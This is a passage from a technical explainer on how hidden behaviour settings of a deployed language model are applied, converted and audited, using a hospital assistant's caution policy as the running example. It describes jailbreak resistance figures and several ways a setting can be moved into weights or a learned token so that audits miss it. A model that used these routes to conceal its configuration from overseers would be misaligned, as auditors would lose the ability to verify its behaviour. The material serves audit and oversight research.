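$$z' = z_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{policy}} - z_{\text{default}})$$

Suppose the default prompt gives the logits (2, 1, 0) and the hospital's policy gives (1, 2, 0). With α = 0, the policy has its ordinary effect, as in the second row of the table above. With α = 1, we get the third row. With α = −1, the two policy terms cancel and the model answers as if the policy did not exist. The input logs would not show that an administrator had chosen that value, just as they would not show a hidden steering vector.

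With amplification at α = 1, the share of instructions followed exactly rose by 1 to 9 percentage points for each of five open-weight models. Amplification also made the wording of instructions matter less. Across five phrasings of the same instructions, one model's score ranged from 57% to 64% without amplification and from 65% to 69% with it.

In another test, closer to the hospital's problem, the system prompt restricted a model to one field, such as medicine, with instructions to refuse everything else. Some of the off-topic questions were disguised to trick the model into answering. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

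| Comparison prompt | α | Answers questions in its field | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% | 18% | 1% |
| Default assistant | 1 | 73% | 61% | 15% |
| Default assistant | 2 | 44% | 81% | 30% |
| "Overly helpful" assistant | 3 | 96% | 63% | 5% |

The paper describes acceptance of legitimate questions as stable at higher guidance strengths, but in its results acceptance falls on all five models compared with the default prompt. A hospital that used α = 2 on this model could end up with an assistant that refuses more than half of its patients' medical questions.

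Comparing the policy with a prompt for an overly helpful assistant avoided most of that loss but did little against disguised questions. The other four models refused those questions less often at α = 3 than with no amplification, probably because the method can only multiply an existing difference between the two sets of logits. If a patient's message leads the model to disregard its policy, the two sets will be nearly equal.

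High strengths also made arithmetic less accurate. At α = 2, Llama's accuracy on school maths fell from 84% to 66%, even when the prompt told it to act as a strong student. The researchers recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1.

### A table of words instead of a second model

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* replaces the second set of logits with word counts. Software compares labelled texts, for example easy and difficult ones, and gives each token a score for how typical it is of the desired kind. At each step, it adds a fixed bonus to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens among those already likely under the model.

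On Llama 3.1 8B, this produced texts at the requested reading level 85% of the time, compared with 37% for a prompt and 35% for DExperts. Guessing among the three levels would give about 33%. The model had no instruction tuning, so the prompt may have done unusually badly.

The score table is the easiest form of guidance to inspect, because a pharmacist could open it and see which words it makes more likely. But it affects a model's style more than its content, so a table that boosts "might" and "perhaps" could produce a reply that sounds careful but still names a dangerous dose.

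### A safety adapter with a mixing dial

Running two models, or one model twice, roughly doubles the computation, which gives a hospital that is short of money a reason to turn the guidance off. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, reduced the extra cost to a few per cent. Their adapter is a small network that reads the activations the main model has already computed and produces its own logits, $z_a$. The server mixes these with the main model's logits, $z_b$:

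$$z' = \lambda z_b + (1-\lambda)\,z_a = z_b + (1-\lambda)(z_a - z_b)$$

As the second form shows, this method also uses a difference of logits, with strength $1-\lambda$. It resembles a blend of weights, but raising λ here would make the assistant less cautious.

In the most successful version, a second small network classifies each question as safe or unsafe. Safe questions get λ = 1, which uses the main model alone, and unsafe ones get λ = 0. The table compares two adapters of this kind with ordinary safety fine-tuning. MT-Bench measures conversation quality, StrongREJECT measures how harmful the answers to dangerous requests are, and JailbreakBench measures how often the model handles such requests safely.

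| Version | MT-Bench (higher is better) | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 7.07 | 0.58 | 15% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 6.37 | 0.04 | 66% |
| Smaller adapter, used when needed | 6.89 | 0.04 | 74% |
| Larger adapter, used when needed | 7.07 | 0.11 | 55% |

The smaller adapter matched fine-tuning on safety and lost much less quality. But the main model, Zephyr-7B, had no safety training, so a hospital starting with an ordinary assistant should expect smaller gains.

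The safety of the whole system depends on the classifier. If it classifies a dangerous question as safe, the patient gets an answer with no guidance. The hospital might also declare λ = 0 when most of its patients received answers at λ = 1.

### Scoring how an answer might continue

Reward-guided methods estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. For each candidate token, a trained scorer predicts the value $V$ of the finished answer, such as the probability that it will be safe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, give the usual rule as

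$$p'(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\lambda V(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's own probability for token $y$ and λ is the strength.

Suppose 40% of answers that begin with "Yes" would be cautious enough, 80% of those that begin with "Perhaps" and 60% of those that begin with "No". With λ = 5, the products λV are 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying a probability by $e^{\lambda V}$ has the same effect as adding λV to its logit, so the logits become (4, 5, 3). Subtracting 3 from each doesn't affect the probabilities and gives (1, 2, 0), the second row of the first table. Setting λ = 10 gives the third row. An auditor who saw only the final probabilities could not tell whether they came from a scorer or from a second prompt.

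Small errors in $V$ can have large effects because the rule uses $V$ in an exponent. Einbinder and colleagues instead remove every token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and leave the proportions among the rest unchanged. With $c$ = 0.5, "Yes" is removed, and "Perhaps" and "No" get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

They also prove a limit on how often the filter interferes with an answer that would have been safe anyway. If $p$ is the probability that the unguided model answers a question safely, the share of safe answers affected is at most

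$$\frac{c}{1-c}\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

where the average is over questions, weighted by how many safe answers each one produces. If $p$ were 0.9 for every question, a threshold of 0.5 would affect at most 11% of safe answers and a threshold of 0.2 at most 3%. The proof assumes a perfect scorer. With a real one, engineers set the threshold using safe answers they have held back, and the guarantee then covers questions of the same kind.

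Unusually for such a coefficient, an auditor could turn this one into a plain, testable claim, such as "the filter changes at most 5% of acceptable answers". But that claim only limits needless changes, and a hospital cares more about dangerous answers that get through. On one dataset, filtering raised the share of harmless answers from 76% to 94%, compared with 80% for the exponential rule. The language model that judged those answers had also labelled the scorer's training data, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

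### Turning a safety limit into one number

With most of these methods, engineers choose the strength by trial and error. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive it from a stated limit on harm. Their method, LARA, uses one model to score how helpful an answer is, $r$, and another to score how harmful it is, $c$. The company sets a limit τ on the average harm score. LARA then converts that limit into a price λ per unit of harm and ranks answers by

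$$r_\lambda = r - \lambda c$$

Suppose an answer that names a dose scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, while one that refers the patient to a pharmacist scores 2 and −1. The first answer has the higher total at λ = 0 (3 against 2), but the second does at λ = 0.6 (2.6 against 1.8).

LARA sets λ, the penalty on harm, using 2,000 sample questions with 20 answers each. Average harm never increases as λ rises, so a simple search finds the lowest λ that meets the harm limit. The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of 20 answers.

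| Limit on average harm (τ) | λ | Average harm achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No value works | – |

As the limit moves from −4.00 to −4.50, λ rises almost thirtyfold but the harm achieved barely changes. An auditor who saw the hospital raise λ from 0.6 to 17 might conclude that the assistant had become far more cautious, even though the model was just running out of safer answers to choose from. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes this as a general limit of methods that select among sampled answers, since they can't pick an answer that the model doesn't produce.

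The hospital should declare τ as well as λ, because τ is closer to a promise about behaviour. But τ only covers the average, so one reply recommending a lethal dose could go unnoticed among thousands of harmless ones. The link between τ and λ is exact only when the server chooses among complete answers, and if the server guides each token instead, λ is a well-motivated guess.

An auditor who uses a general-purpose model to judge the effect of λ could wrongly conclude that it has none. When GPT-4o-mini rated the chosen answers, its scores hardly changed between λ = 0 and λ = 2, although the specialised scoring models' scores differed clearly. Chittepu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models.

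### Why the coefficient says little by itself

The coefficient means little without the prompt, table or network it multiplies and the code that combines them, as with a steering vector or a blend. In *To Intervene or Not* (2026), a second model takes over whenever the main model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. Results varied widely with the choice of second model, and some pairs did worse than the main model alone.

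The right strength also depends on the task. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reports that guidance worked best at a strength of about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions, but at 0.2 to 0.3 when the model wrote text. Larger strengths caused steep declines in written text because early changes affect every later token. An auditor who tested the hospital's assistant with a multiple-choice medical exam could approve a strength that makes its written answers much worse.

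Some systems have no fixed coefficient to declare. The method in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) recalculates the weight on each objective for every block of tokens, favouring whichever objective is doing worst. The weight on safety can change several times within one reply, so the hospital could declare only the rule that sets the weight, as with a blend chosen separately for each question.

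### What sampling options can change

After any guidance, the server draws a token, and many services let the caller set options that affect the draw. The caller is the software that sends requests to the model, and here it belongs to the hospital. Patients can change these options only if the hospital puts them in the chat window.

The most common option is temperature, $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a low one favours the most likely token. Another option, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If top-p is 0.5, the model chooses between A and B.

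These sampling options can weaken guidance without any change to its code. With the guided logits (1, 2, 0), raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of "Yes" from 24% to 31%. A very low temperature can remove the effect of mild guidance. If the code added only (−0.4, 0.4, 0), the chance of "Perhaps" would rise from 24% to 41% at a temperature of 1, but "Yes" would still be the most likely token. At a temperature of zero the server always picks the most likely token, so every reply would begin with "Yes", as it would without guidance. An auditor therefore needs to know the sampling options as well as α.

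Some developers have now removed most of this control. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature and limits top-p to between 0.99 and 1. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says the newer models keep an earlier restriction on sampling options and also reject requests in which the caller has written the start of the answer. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the service will ignore temperature and top-p for that model. A hospital could therefore request a temperature of zero and record it in its documentation even though the setting was never applied.

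A caller's options may interfere with what a developer adds to the output. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the company's watermark if the request changes the temperature or top-p. Text watermarks usually work by slightly favouring certain tokens, much as guidance does, so changing these settings could also interfere with a hospital's caution setting if the developer applied it during decoding.

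### What token probabilities reveal

Google Cloud can return the logarithm of the probability of each token the model chose. An auditor who has these figures for the same model with and without guidance can recover the numbers that the guidance added. In the example, the chance of "Yes" falls from 0.67 to 0.24, and the logarithm of 0.24/0.67 is about −1. The same calculation gives 1 for "Perhaps" and 0 for "No". In general, the results differ from the added numbers by a constant, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

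The difficulty is getting the unguided figures. If the hospital runs an open-weight model, the auditor can run a separate copy of it without the guidance code. If the hospital rents a closed model, only the developer can do this.

The auditor also has to know whether the server records the probabilities before or after applying the guidance. If it records them before, it may report a 24% chance for "Perhaps" even though two-thirds of replies begin with that word. This mismatch would show that something had changed the probabilities after they were recorded, but the cause could be a different temperature rather than the guidance.

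### Who can switch it off

Whoever controls the server can easily switch guidance off by removing the code or setting the guidance strength to zero, and the model generates without it from the next token on. An administrator controls the server at a hospital that runs its own model, and the developer controls it if the model is rented.

Guidance is also easy to lose by accident. If a software update left out the guidance code, the server would still produce fluent answers and nothing would look broken. The hospital could guard against this by configuring the server not to start without the code, and by logging the changed logits for a sample of replies.

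Patients can't switch guidance off from the chat window, but their messages can defeat it. Llama's low refusal rates on disguised questions and the adapters' 55% to 74% on JailbreakBench suggest a middling score for resistance to users. No published test seems to have compared guidance with steering vectors or weight blends against the same attempts to defeat them.

Guidance during decoding is as opaque as a steering vector, except when it uses a table of words, which hospital staff can read. Verifiability is moderate if the auditor can inspect the server. The auditor has to confirm the main model, the second model or scorer, the coefficient, the sampling options and the order in which the code applies them. Re-running a recorded answer could check several of these together.

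## Can the same change be moved from one mechanism to another?

The hospital could start with a written policy and later turn it into a steering vector, an adapter or a change to the weights. It might do this for an honest reason, such as saving the computation that a long prompt adds to every conversation. Some of these conversions reproduce the original effect exactly, and others only approximate it. An auditor who looks for the setting in its old form could miss it after any of them.

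### Storing a vector or an adapter in the weights

Many layers multiply their input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and then add a fixed list of numbers $b$, called a bias. An engineer can absorb a steering vector into that bias:

$$Wx + b + \alpha v = Wx + (b + \alpha v)$$

If the bias $b$ is (0.2, 0.1) and the scaled steering vector $\alpha v$ is (1, −0.5), adding them gives a new bias of (1.2, −0.4). With this bias, the model behaves as it did when the vector was added at runtime, and the server needs no steering code. *Why Steering Works* (2026) therefore treats steering as a special case of changing the weights, closely related to LoRA adapters.

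*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) gave the formula for building a truthfulness vector into a model's weights. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jujipotle's *honest_llama_7B* has such a vector in its ordinary weights. The model's description gives the vector's strength, and without that description a visitor to the page would have no sign of the vector. By contrast, zhengxuanzenwu's *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B* keeps its intervention in separate files for individual layers, which any visitor can see in the file list.

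The conversion needs a bias to edit, and Llama and Gemma models lack the most convenient ones, as Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) note in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. An engineer would have to add new entries to the model file, which an auditor would notice when comparing it with the published original. Where the biases already exist, the edited model keeps its architecture and runs in ordinary serving software, as *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) points out.

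A bias also acts on every token the model processes, so it can't replace the four-token vectors that Bao and colleagues trained, or a vector that software adds only when the question is about medicines.

A push that varies with the activations can sometimes go into the weights too. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, show that a linear layer can absorb steering exactly when the steered activations are an affine function of the original ones, meaning a matrix times the activations plus a constant:

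$$h' = Mh + c$$

A layer that computed $Wx + b$ then computes $MWx + (Mb + c)$, which has the same form. The selective rule from Herbster and colleagues is not affine, because it leaves tokens above a threshold unchanged, and a matrix and a bias cannot express that condition. It would be affine if it moved every token to the target, since the result would be $h + (s - h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$.

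Merging an adapter is simpler. An engineer computes $W + s\,BA$ once and saves the result. The merged model gives the same answers as before, apart from rounding, but it has no separate adapter file and the server has no strength $s$ to turn down. Nobody can recover $s$ from the merged weights, because halving $s$ and doubling $B$ gives the same product.

### Imitating a prompt with steering

Turning a prompt into a steering vector is harder because a prompt affects some tokens much more than others. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this by running a reply that a model had written under a prompt through the same model without the prompt. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get the prompt's effect on each token. When the prompt told Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the effect was strong on some tokens and barely present on others.

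An ordinary steering vector shifts the activations at every token equally. In the layer where it was applied, it left the activations further from those produced by prompting than no steering did, although later layers partly corrected this.

Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a form of steering to imitate the prompt token by token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\ w \cdot h + c)$$

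Here $z$ is the steering direction, and $\lambda(h)$ is the size of the push, computed from the token's activations. The table shows how strongly steered and prompted replies displayed three personality traits, with steering adjusted so that both sets of replies were equally coherent.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Mean-difference vector at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
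| Constant vectors at every layer, trained to imitate the prompt | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific steering at every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The constant vectors in the third row did about as well as the token-specific ones, so steering can reproduce a prompt's behaviour without copying how the prompt works. But from layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, token-specific steering matched the prompt's activations more closely than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. An auditor looking only at those activations might struggle to tell steering from prompting.

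The imitation worked less well for instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them when they were in the prompt but at most 71.9% with steering. Some contained a detail such as the number of sections to write, which a single steering direction doesn't represent. The hospital might therefore be able to convert "be cautious about doses" but not "refer questions about children under 12 to a pharmacist".

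*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) works out when steering can match a prompt exactly. The proof concerns attention, the part of a layer that carries information between tokens. Attention outputs a weighted average of values from the tokens available to it. For example, if two tokens have weights of 2 and 1 and values of 1 and 4, adding a prompt token with weight 1 and value 8 gives an average of (2 + 4 + 8)/4 = 3.5. Steering can produce the same average without the prompt token by changing the second token's weight to 2 and its value to 6.

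That change works at only one point in the reply. If the model gives the prompt token a weight of 3 when it computes a later word, the prompted average becomes (2 + 4 + 24)/6 = 5. The second token would then need a weight of 4 and a value of 7 to match it.

Zhu and Zhu prove that a match between steering and prompting exists for a single attention head if the other activations are held constant. In a real reply, those activations change with every word. The possible error grows with the distance from the states where the match holds, and in tests on OLMo 3 7B, longer prompts generally produced larger errors. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent when a model writes freely.

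In tests across four models and five tasks, steering only the last token of the input, or five tokens starting there, often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply and did less damage to the model's abilities. If the hospital's server worked this way, an auditor who checked for steering halfway through a reply would find none, even though steering had shaped the answer.

### Training a prompt into the weights

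In principle, a change to the weights can replace a prompt exactly. *Learning without training* (2025) derived such a change for a simple model, and Goldwaser and colleagues extended the result to current architectures. On Gemma 3, the altered model without the prompt produced almost exactly the same logits as the original model with it. But the required change differs for every token, so software has to use the prompt to recompute it each time.

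*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) combined these changes into one reusable edit. On a small Gemma 3 model, the prompt and the edit both gave 100% accuracy at adding numbers. Replacing the prompt with the edit lowered accuracy from 97% to 93% for translating French words, and from 79% to 48% for naming capital cities.

Engineers more often use further training, known as context distillation. In the version from Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, a "student" model receives a patient's question without the hospital's policy and writes a reply. A "teacher", which can be a frozen copy of the same model, then reads the policy, the question and that reply. At each token, software compares the probabilities the two models give to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce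 the difference:

$$\sum_y p_S(y)\,\log\frac{p_S(y)}{p_T(y)}$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token $y$. In the ibuprofen example, the student might give "Yes", "Perhaps" and "No" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the teacher gives 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The sum is then about 0.44, and it reaches zero only when the two models give the same probabilities. After training, the hospital can delete the policy from the input.

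Ye and colleagues tested this with a medical system prompt. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions.

| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | After distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% |

The distilled models outperformed the prompted ones, so distillation did more than copy the prompt's effect, probably because training also gave the models practice on similar questions. That practice helps on an exam, but a hospital that distilled its policy this way would also get changes in behaviour that were not in the policy. The experiment did not test whether users could override the distilled policy more or less easily than the prompt.

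The same approach works for longer documents. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) writes each document into its own adapter, so the hospital could also move a treatment guideline out of the input.

Another conversion shortens the prompt without changing the weights. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, replaced prompts of up to 3,000 tokens with a single learned token, a list of numbers that corresponds to no word. It kept 98.9% of the full prompts' performance on average. A pharmacist who could read the hospital's policy in the original prompt could not read it in this token.

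Part of the training teaches the model to write out the original prompt when it receives the learned token followed by a second, helper token. An auditor with the helper token might therefore recover the policy. A deployer that wanted to hide its policy could skip this part of the training.

### Blending weights and blending logits

A company can combine an ordinary model and a cautious one by blending either their weights or their logits. Even with the same blending proportion λ, the two methods generally give different results. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proves that they agree if the model's output is a linear function of its weights everywhere between the two versions.

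Real models are not linear, so blending two versions' weights can give a different result from averaging their outputs. Take a model with one weight $w$ and an output of $w^2$. If the ordinary version has $w = 1$ and the cautious one has $w = 3$, the halfway blend of weights is 2, which gives an output of 4. Averaging the two outputs, 1 and 9, gives 5. If the cautious version had $w = 1.2$, blending the weights would give 1.21 and averaging the outputs would give 1.22. The gap between the two results is a hundredth as large when the weights are a tenth as far apart.

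This pattern holds more generally. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) shows that when the models are close, the gap shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between them. *Model soups* (2022) gives an exact formula for the gap, which depends on how sharply the output curves between the models. The gap is usually small for two fine-tuned versions of one model, but it can still matter, since *BUMP* (2026) reports that combining the two kinds of blend gave higher accuracy than either alone.

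An auditor who approved a weight blend at λ = 0.6 would have to test a logit blend at 0.6 separately. Calculating λ from the weights would give zero for the logit blend.

### What a rule about one mechanism misses

A rule requiring the hospital to publish its system prompt covers the caution policy only while the policy is in the prompt. The hospital could distil the policy into the weights, publish an empty prompt and still comply. Checks aimed at other mechanisms have the same weakness.

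| Conversion | A check that would miss the result | Where the setting is now |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt trained into the weights | Reading the input logs | Spread across the weights |
| Prompt replaced by a learned token | Reading the prompt as text | A list of numbers in the input |
| Vector stored as a bias | Searching the server for steering code | The model's weights file |
| Adapter merged | Listing the adapters in use | The model's weights file |
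| Weight blend replaced by a logit blend | Calculating λ from the weights | The code that chooses each token |

The first two conversions also turn a setting that hospital staff can read into one they can only test. The hospital could publish the original policy alongside the converted model, but the policy would then describe only what the hospital wanted, and staff would have to test the model to see how closely it complies.

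### Do conversions leave evidence?

An auditor cannot rely on conversion errors to detect that a change has been moved from one mechanism to another. Storing a vector as a bias or merging an adapter introduces only rounding error. Other conversions reduce accuracy on some tasks but not others, so an auditor who tested the edit from Mazzawi and colleagues on sums would find no loss. An auditor who did find a loss could not identify its cause from the loss alone.

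The evidence is stronger that converting a vector into a weight edit leaves a lasting trace. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five open models to make their replies shorter, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. They repeated this with an edit to another behaviour. In every case, fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit. A deployer that converts a vector and then keeps training the model is therefore unlikely to erase the trace by accident.

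However, Glass and colleagues used the original weights and the direction of the edit to measure what remained, and an auditor of a closed model has neither. If a developer builds a policy into a model before releasing it, there may be no public version without the edit.

An edit can also remain in the weights after its effect on behaviour has gone. SOLAR-10.7B, one of the five models, wrote replies averaging 127 tokens before the edit and 72 after it. One kind of fine-tuning then brought the average back to 128, although the edit was still almost intact. An auditor who found a caution edit in the hospital's weights would therefore still have to test whether the assistant was cautious.

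An auditor's work is much easier if the hospital keeps the original model and whatever it converted. For a stored vector or a merged adapter, the auditor can repeat the conversion and check that the two files match. Distillation involves random sampling, so a second run would produce different weights, and the auditor would have to compare the two models' answers instead.

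## What can an outsider infer about the setting from the model's answers?

A check aimed at one mechanism can miss a setting that has moved to another. Studying the answers avoids that problem, because any setting that matters to patients must change what the assistant writes. Anyone who can send questions can collect this evidence, usually very cheaply. But very different settings can change the answers in the same way.

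### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose the hospital says that its assistant is a certain open-weight model with a published policy as its system prompt. An auditor can run the same model with the same policy, then ask both this copy and the hospital's assistant the same question about ibuprofen 100 times each. If 27 of the copy's replies begin with "Ask" and 45 of the assistant's do, the settings may differ, or the gap may be due to chance.

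The auditor can use a two-sample test to judge whether the gap is due to luck. The auditor pools the 200 replies, splits them at random into two groups of 100, records the gap between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. A gap of 18 or more appears in only about 1% of these splits, so luck is a poor explanation. The usual threshold is 5%, which gives a false alarm in one of every 20 audits where nothing differs.

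The auditor also needs a trusted reference for comparison. If the hospital rents a closed model, the auditor could send the published policy to the developer's own service and compare the answers, or compare this month's answers with last month's. Comparing months can't reveal a setting that was wrong from the start.

Looking only at the first word wastes most of each reply. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole texts by counting the positions at which two replies have the same character or token. With $\bar{k}$ for the average count, the difference between sets $A$ and $B$ is

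$$D = \bar{k}(A,A) + \bar{k}(B,B) - 2\,\bar{k}(A,B)$$

If replies match at 30 positions on average within each set but at only 25 across the sets, $D$ is 10. If both sets come from one distribution, $D$ is close to zero.

With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change, such as compressed weights or a watermark) was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each a model as offered by one company) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11 as differing from Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as a different model would have.

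### Testing for a known prompt

Prompt Detective (Levin et al., 2025) tests whether a service is using a particular prompt. It is meant for companies that suspect someone of copying their prompt, but an auditor could use it to check whether the hospital is using its published policy.

In the procedure that Kröger and Barkett (2025) describe in *Don't Change My View*, the auditor asks the service and a reference model with the known prompt the same questions several times. Software turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each set of replies, and measures how similar the two averages are. Shuffling the replies to each question between the sets shows how low the similarity could fall by chance.

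Kröger and Barkett used this method to look for religious and political slant in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. In each experiment, they asked five general questions under a neutral prompt and a biased one, then compared the answers. Across all their experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt was the same. Some biased prompts told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it, and general questions about politics still exposed those prompts. Ordinary questions about medicines might therefore expose a hospital that was steering patients to its own pharmacy, though that kind of steering probably changes a model's answers less than a new set of beliefs does.

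Levin and colleagues found that the test can detect changes as small as typing errors in a system prompt. An auditor therefore can't tell from an alarm whether the hospital has dropped its rule about doses or corrected a spelling mistake. If there is no alarm, the result is only "insufficient evidence" of a difference. That result can't confirm that the hospital is using the policy it published, because an auditor who collects too few answers will get it for almost any prompt.

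### The cost of detecting a small shift

A change of prompt can be easy to detect because it affects the wording of whole answers. A small shift in one particular behaviour takes far more data. If the reference gives some answer, such as naming a dose, at a rate of $p_1$ and the service does so at $p_2$, the number of answers needed from each side is roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

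where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. The constants correspond to a 5% threshold for false alarms and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference.

| Reference rate | Rate at the hospital | Answers needed from each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | about 690 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,750 |
| 10% | 10.5% | about 58,000 |

The last row shows the first row's case when an engineer applies the change to only a tenth of patients. Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. An auditor with an open-weight copy of the model can measure the reference rate almost exactly, and then needs about 320 answers from the hospital to tell 10% from 15%.

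Repeating the test brings another problem. An auditor who tests once a week at the 5% threshold has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets. A program scores each pair of answers for one behaviour, and a small neural network bets on which score came from which model. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and each round multiplies it by

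$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the scores of the reference's answer and the service's, $\phi$ is the network's output, and $\epsilon$ is how much change the auditor will tolerate. If the behaviour has changed by no more than that, the chance of the money ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the auditor continues. Suppose the network gains 0.1 every round. With no tolerance, the alarm comes after 32 rounds, and with $\epsilon = 0.05$ it comes after 67.

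Richter and colleagues tried this on models whose safety training they had removed to varying degrees, scoring the answers for toxicity. Given up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time. The hospital's auditor would need a program that scores caution reliably, but could then check only whether the assistant had become less careful and ignore changes such as corrected spelling mistakes.

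### When a changed prompt looks like a different model

Most tests of this kind are meant to catch companies that sell one model and serve a cheaper one. A hidden system prompt also changes the model's answers, so a company that serves the model it sold can still fail the test. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by changing the system message of small open models without changing their weights.

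They compared four tests, including the text comparison by Gao and colleagues and a test of whether replies have similar meanings, adapted from a model-identification program called LLMmap. A third, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), takes one reply from the service and about 100 from the reference model, then ranks the service's reply among them by how probable its tokens are under the reference model. If the service matches the reference model, every rank is equally likely.

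The fourth test, the paper's own AgentProv, is based on a model's choice of tools rather than its text. Tools are outside programs, such as a calendar, that many models can call. AgentProv offers a model several tools that do the same job under different names and records which one it picks, 50 times in each of 20 situations. These preferences come mostly from training, and they distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models. The table shows how many models three of the tests wrongly reported as substituted.

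| Text added to an unchanged model | Text comparison | Rank test | Tool choices (AgentProv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single blank space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| A general safety policy | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Instructions for an agent that uses tools | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

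With the texts in the first three rows, the text comparison wrongly flagged an honest provider in 67% of cases, the rank test in 53%, the LLMmap test in 20% and AgentProv in 7%.

AgentProv is built to ignore system prompts, so it can't audit them. These figures count an alarm as false when only the prompt changed. For the hospital's auditor, who needs to know whether someone changed the prompt, those alarms are correct detections, and AgentProv missed nearly all of the changes. It didn't detect the safety policy, which is the closest match to the hospital's own, on any of the six models. An administrator could probably delete the caution policy without affecting AgentProv's result.

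Using both kinds of test can narrow down the cause. If the text has changed but the tool choices have not, a new prompt is more likely than a new model. Wang and colleagues checked nine commercial endpoints and saw this pattern on several of them. The text comparison flagged eight endpoints, the rank test seven and AgentProv two. Wang and colleagues did not know the companies' true settings, so they treat their explanations as tentative. Compressing one model's weights to four bits also set off the text comparison and the rank test but not AgentProv, so a new prompt is not the only possible cause of the pattern.

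### Counting tokens

Token counts are a more direct sign of a hidden prompt. Services that charge by the token report how many tokens each request contained. For an open-weight model, the auditor can apply the official chat template to a message and count the tokens. If the service always reports 25 more than that, it has probably added about 25 tokens of its own.

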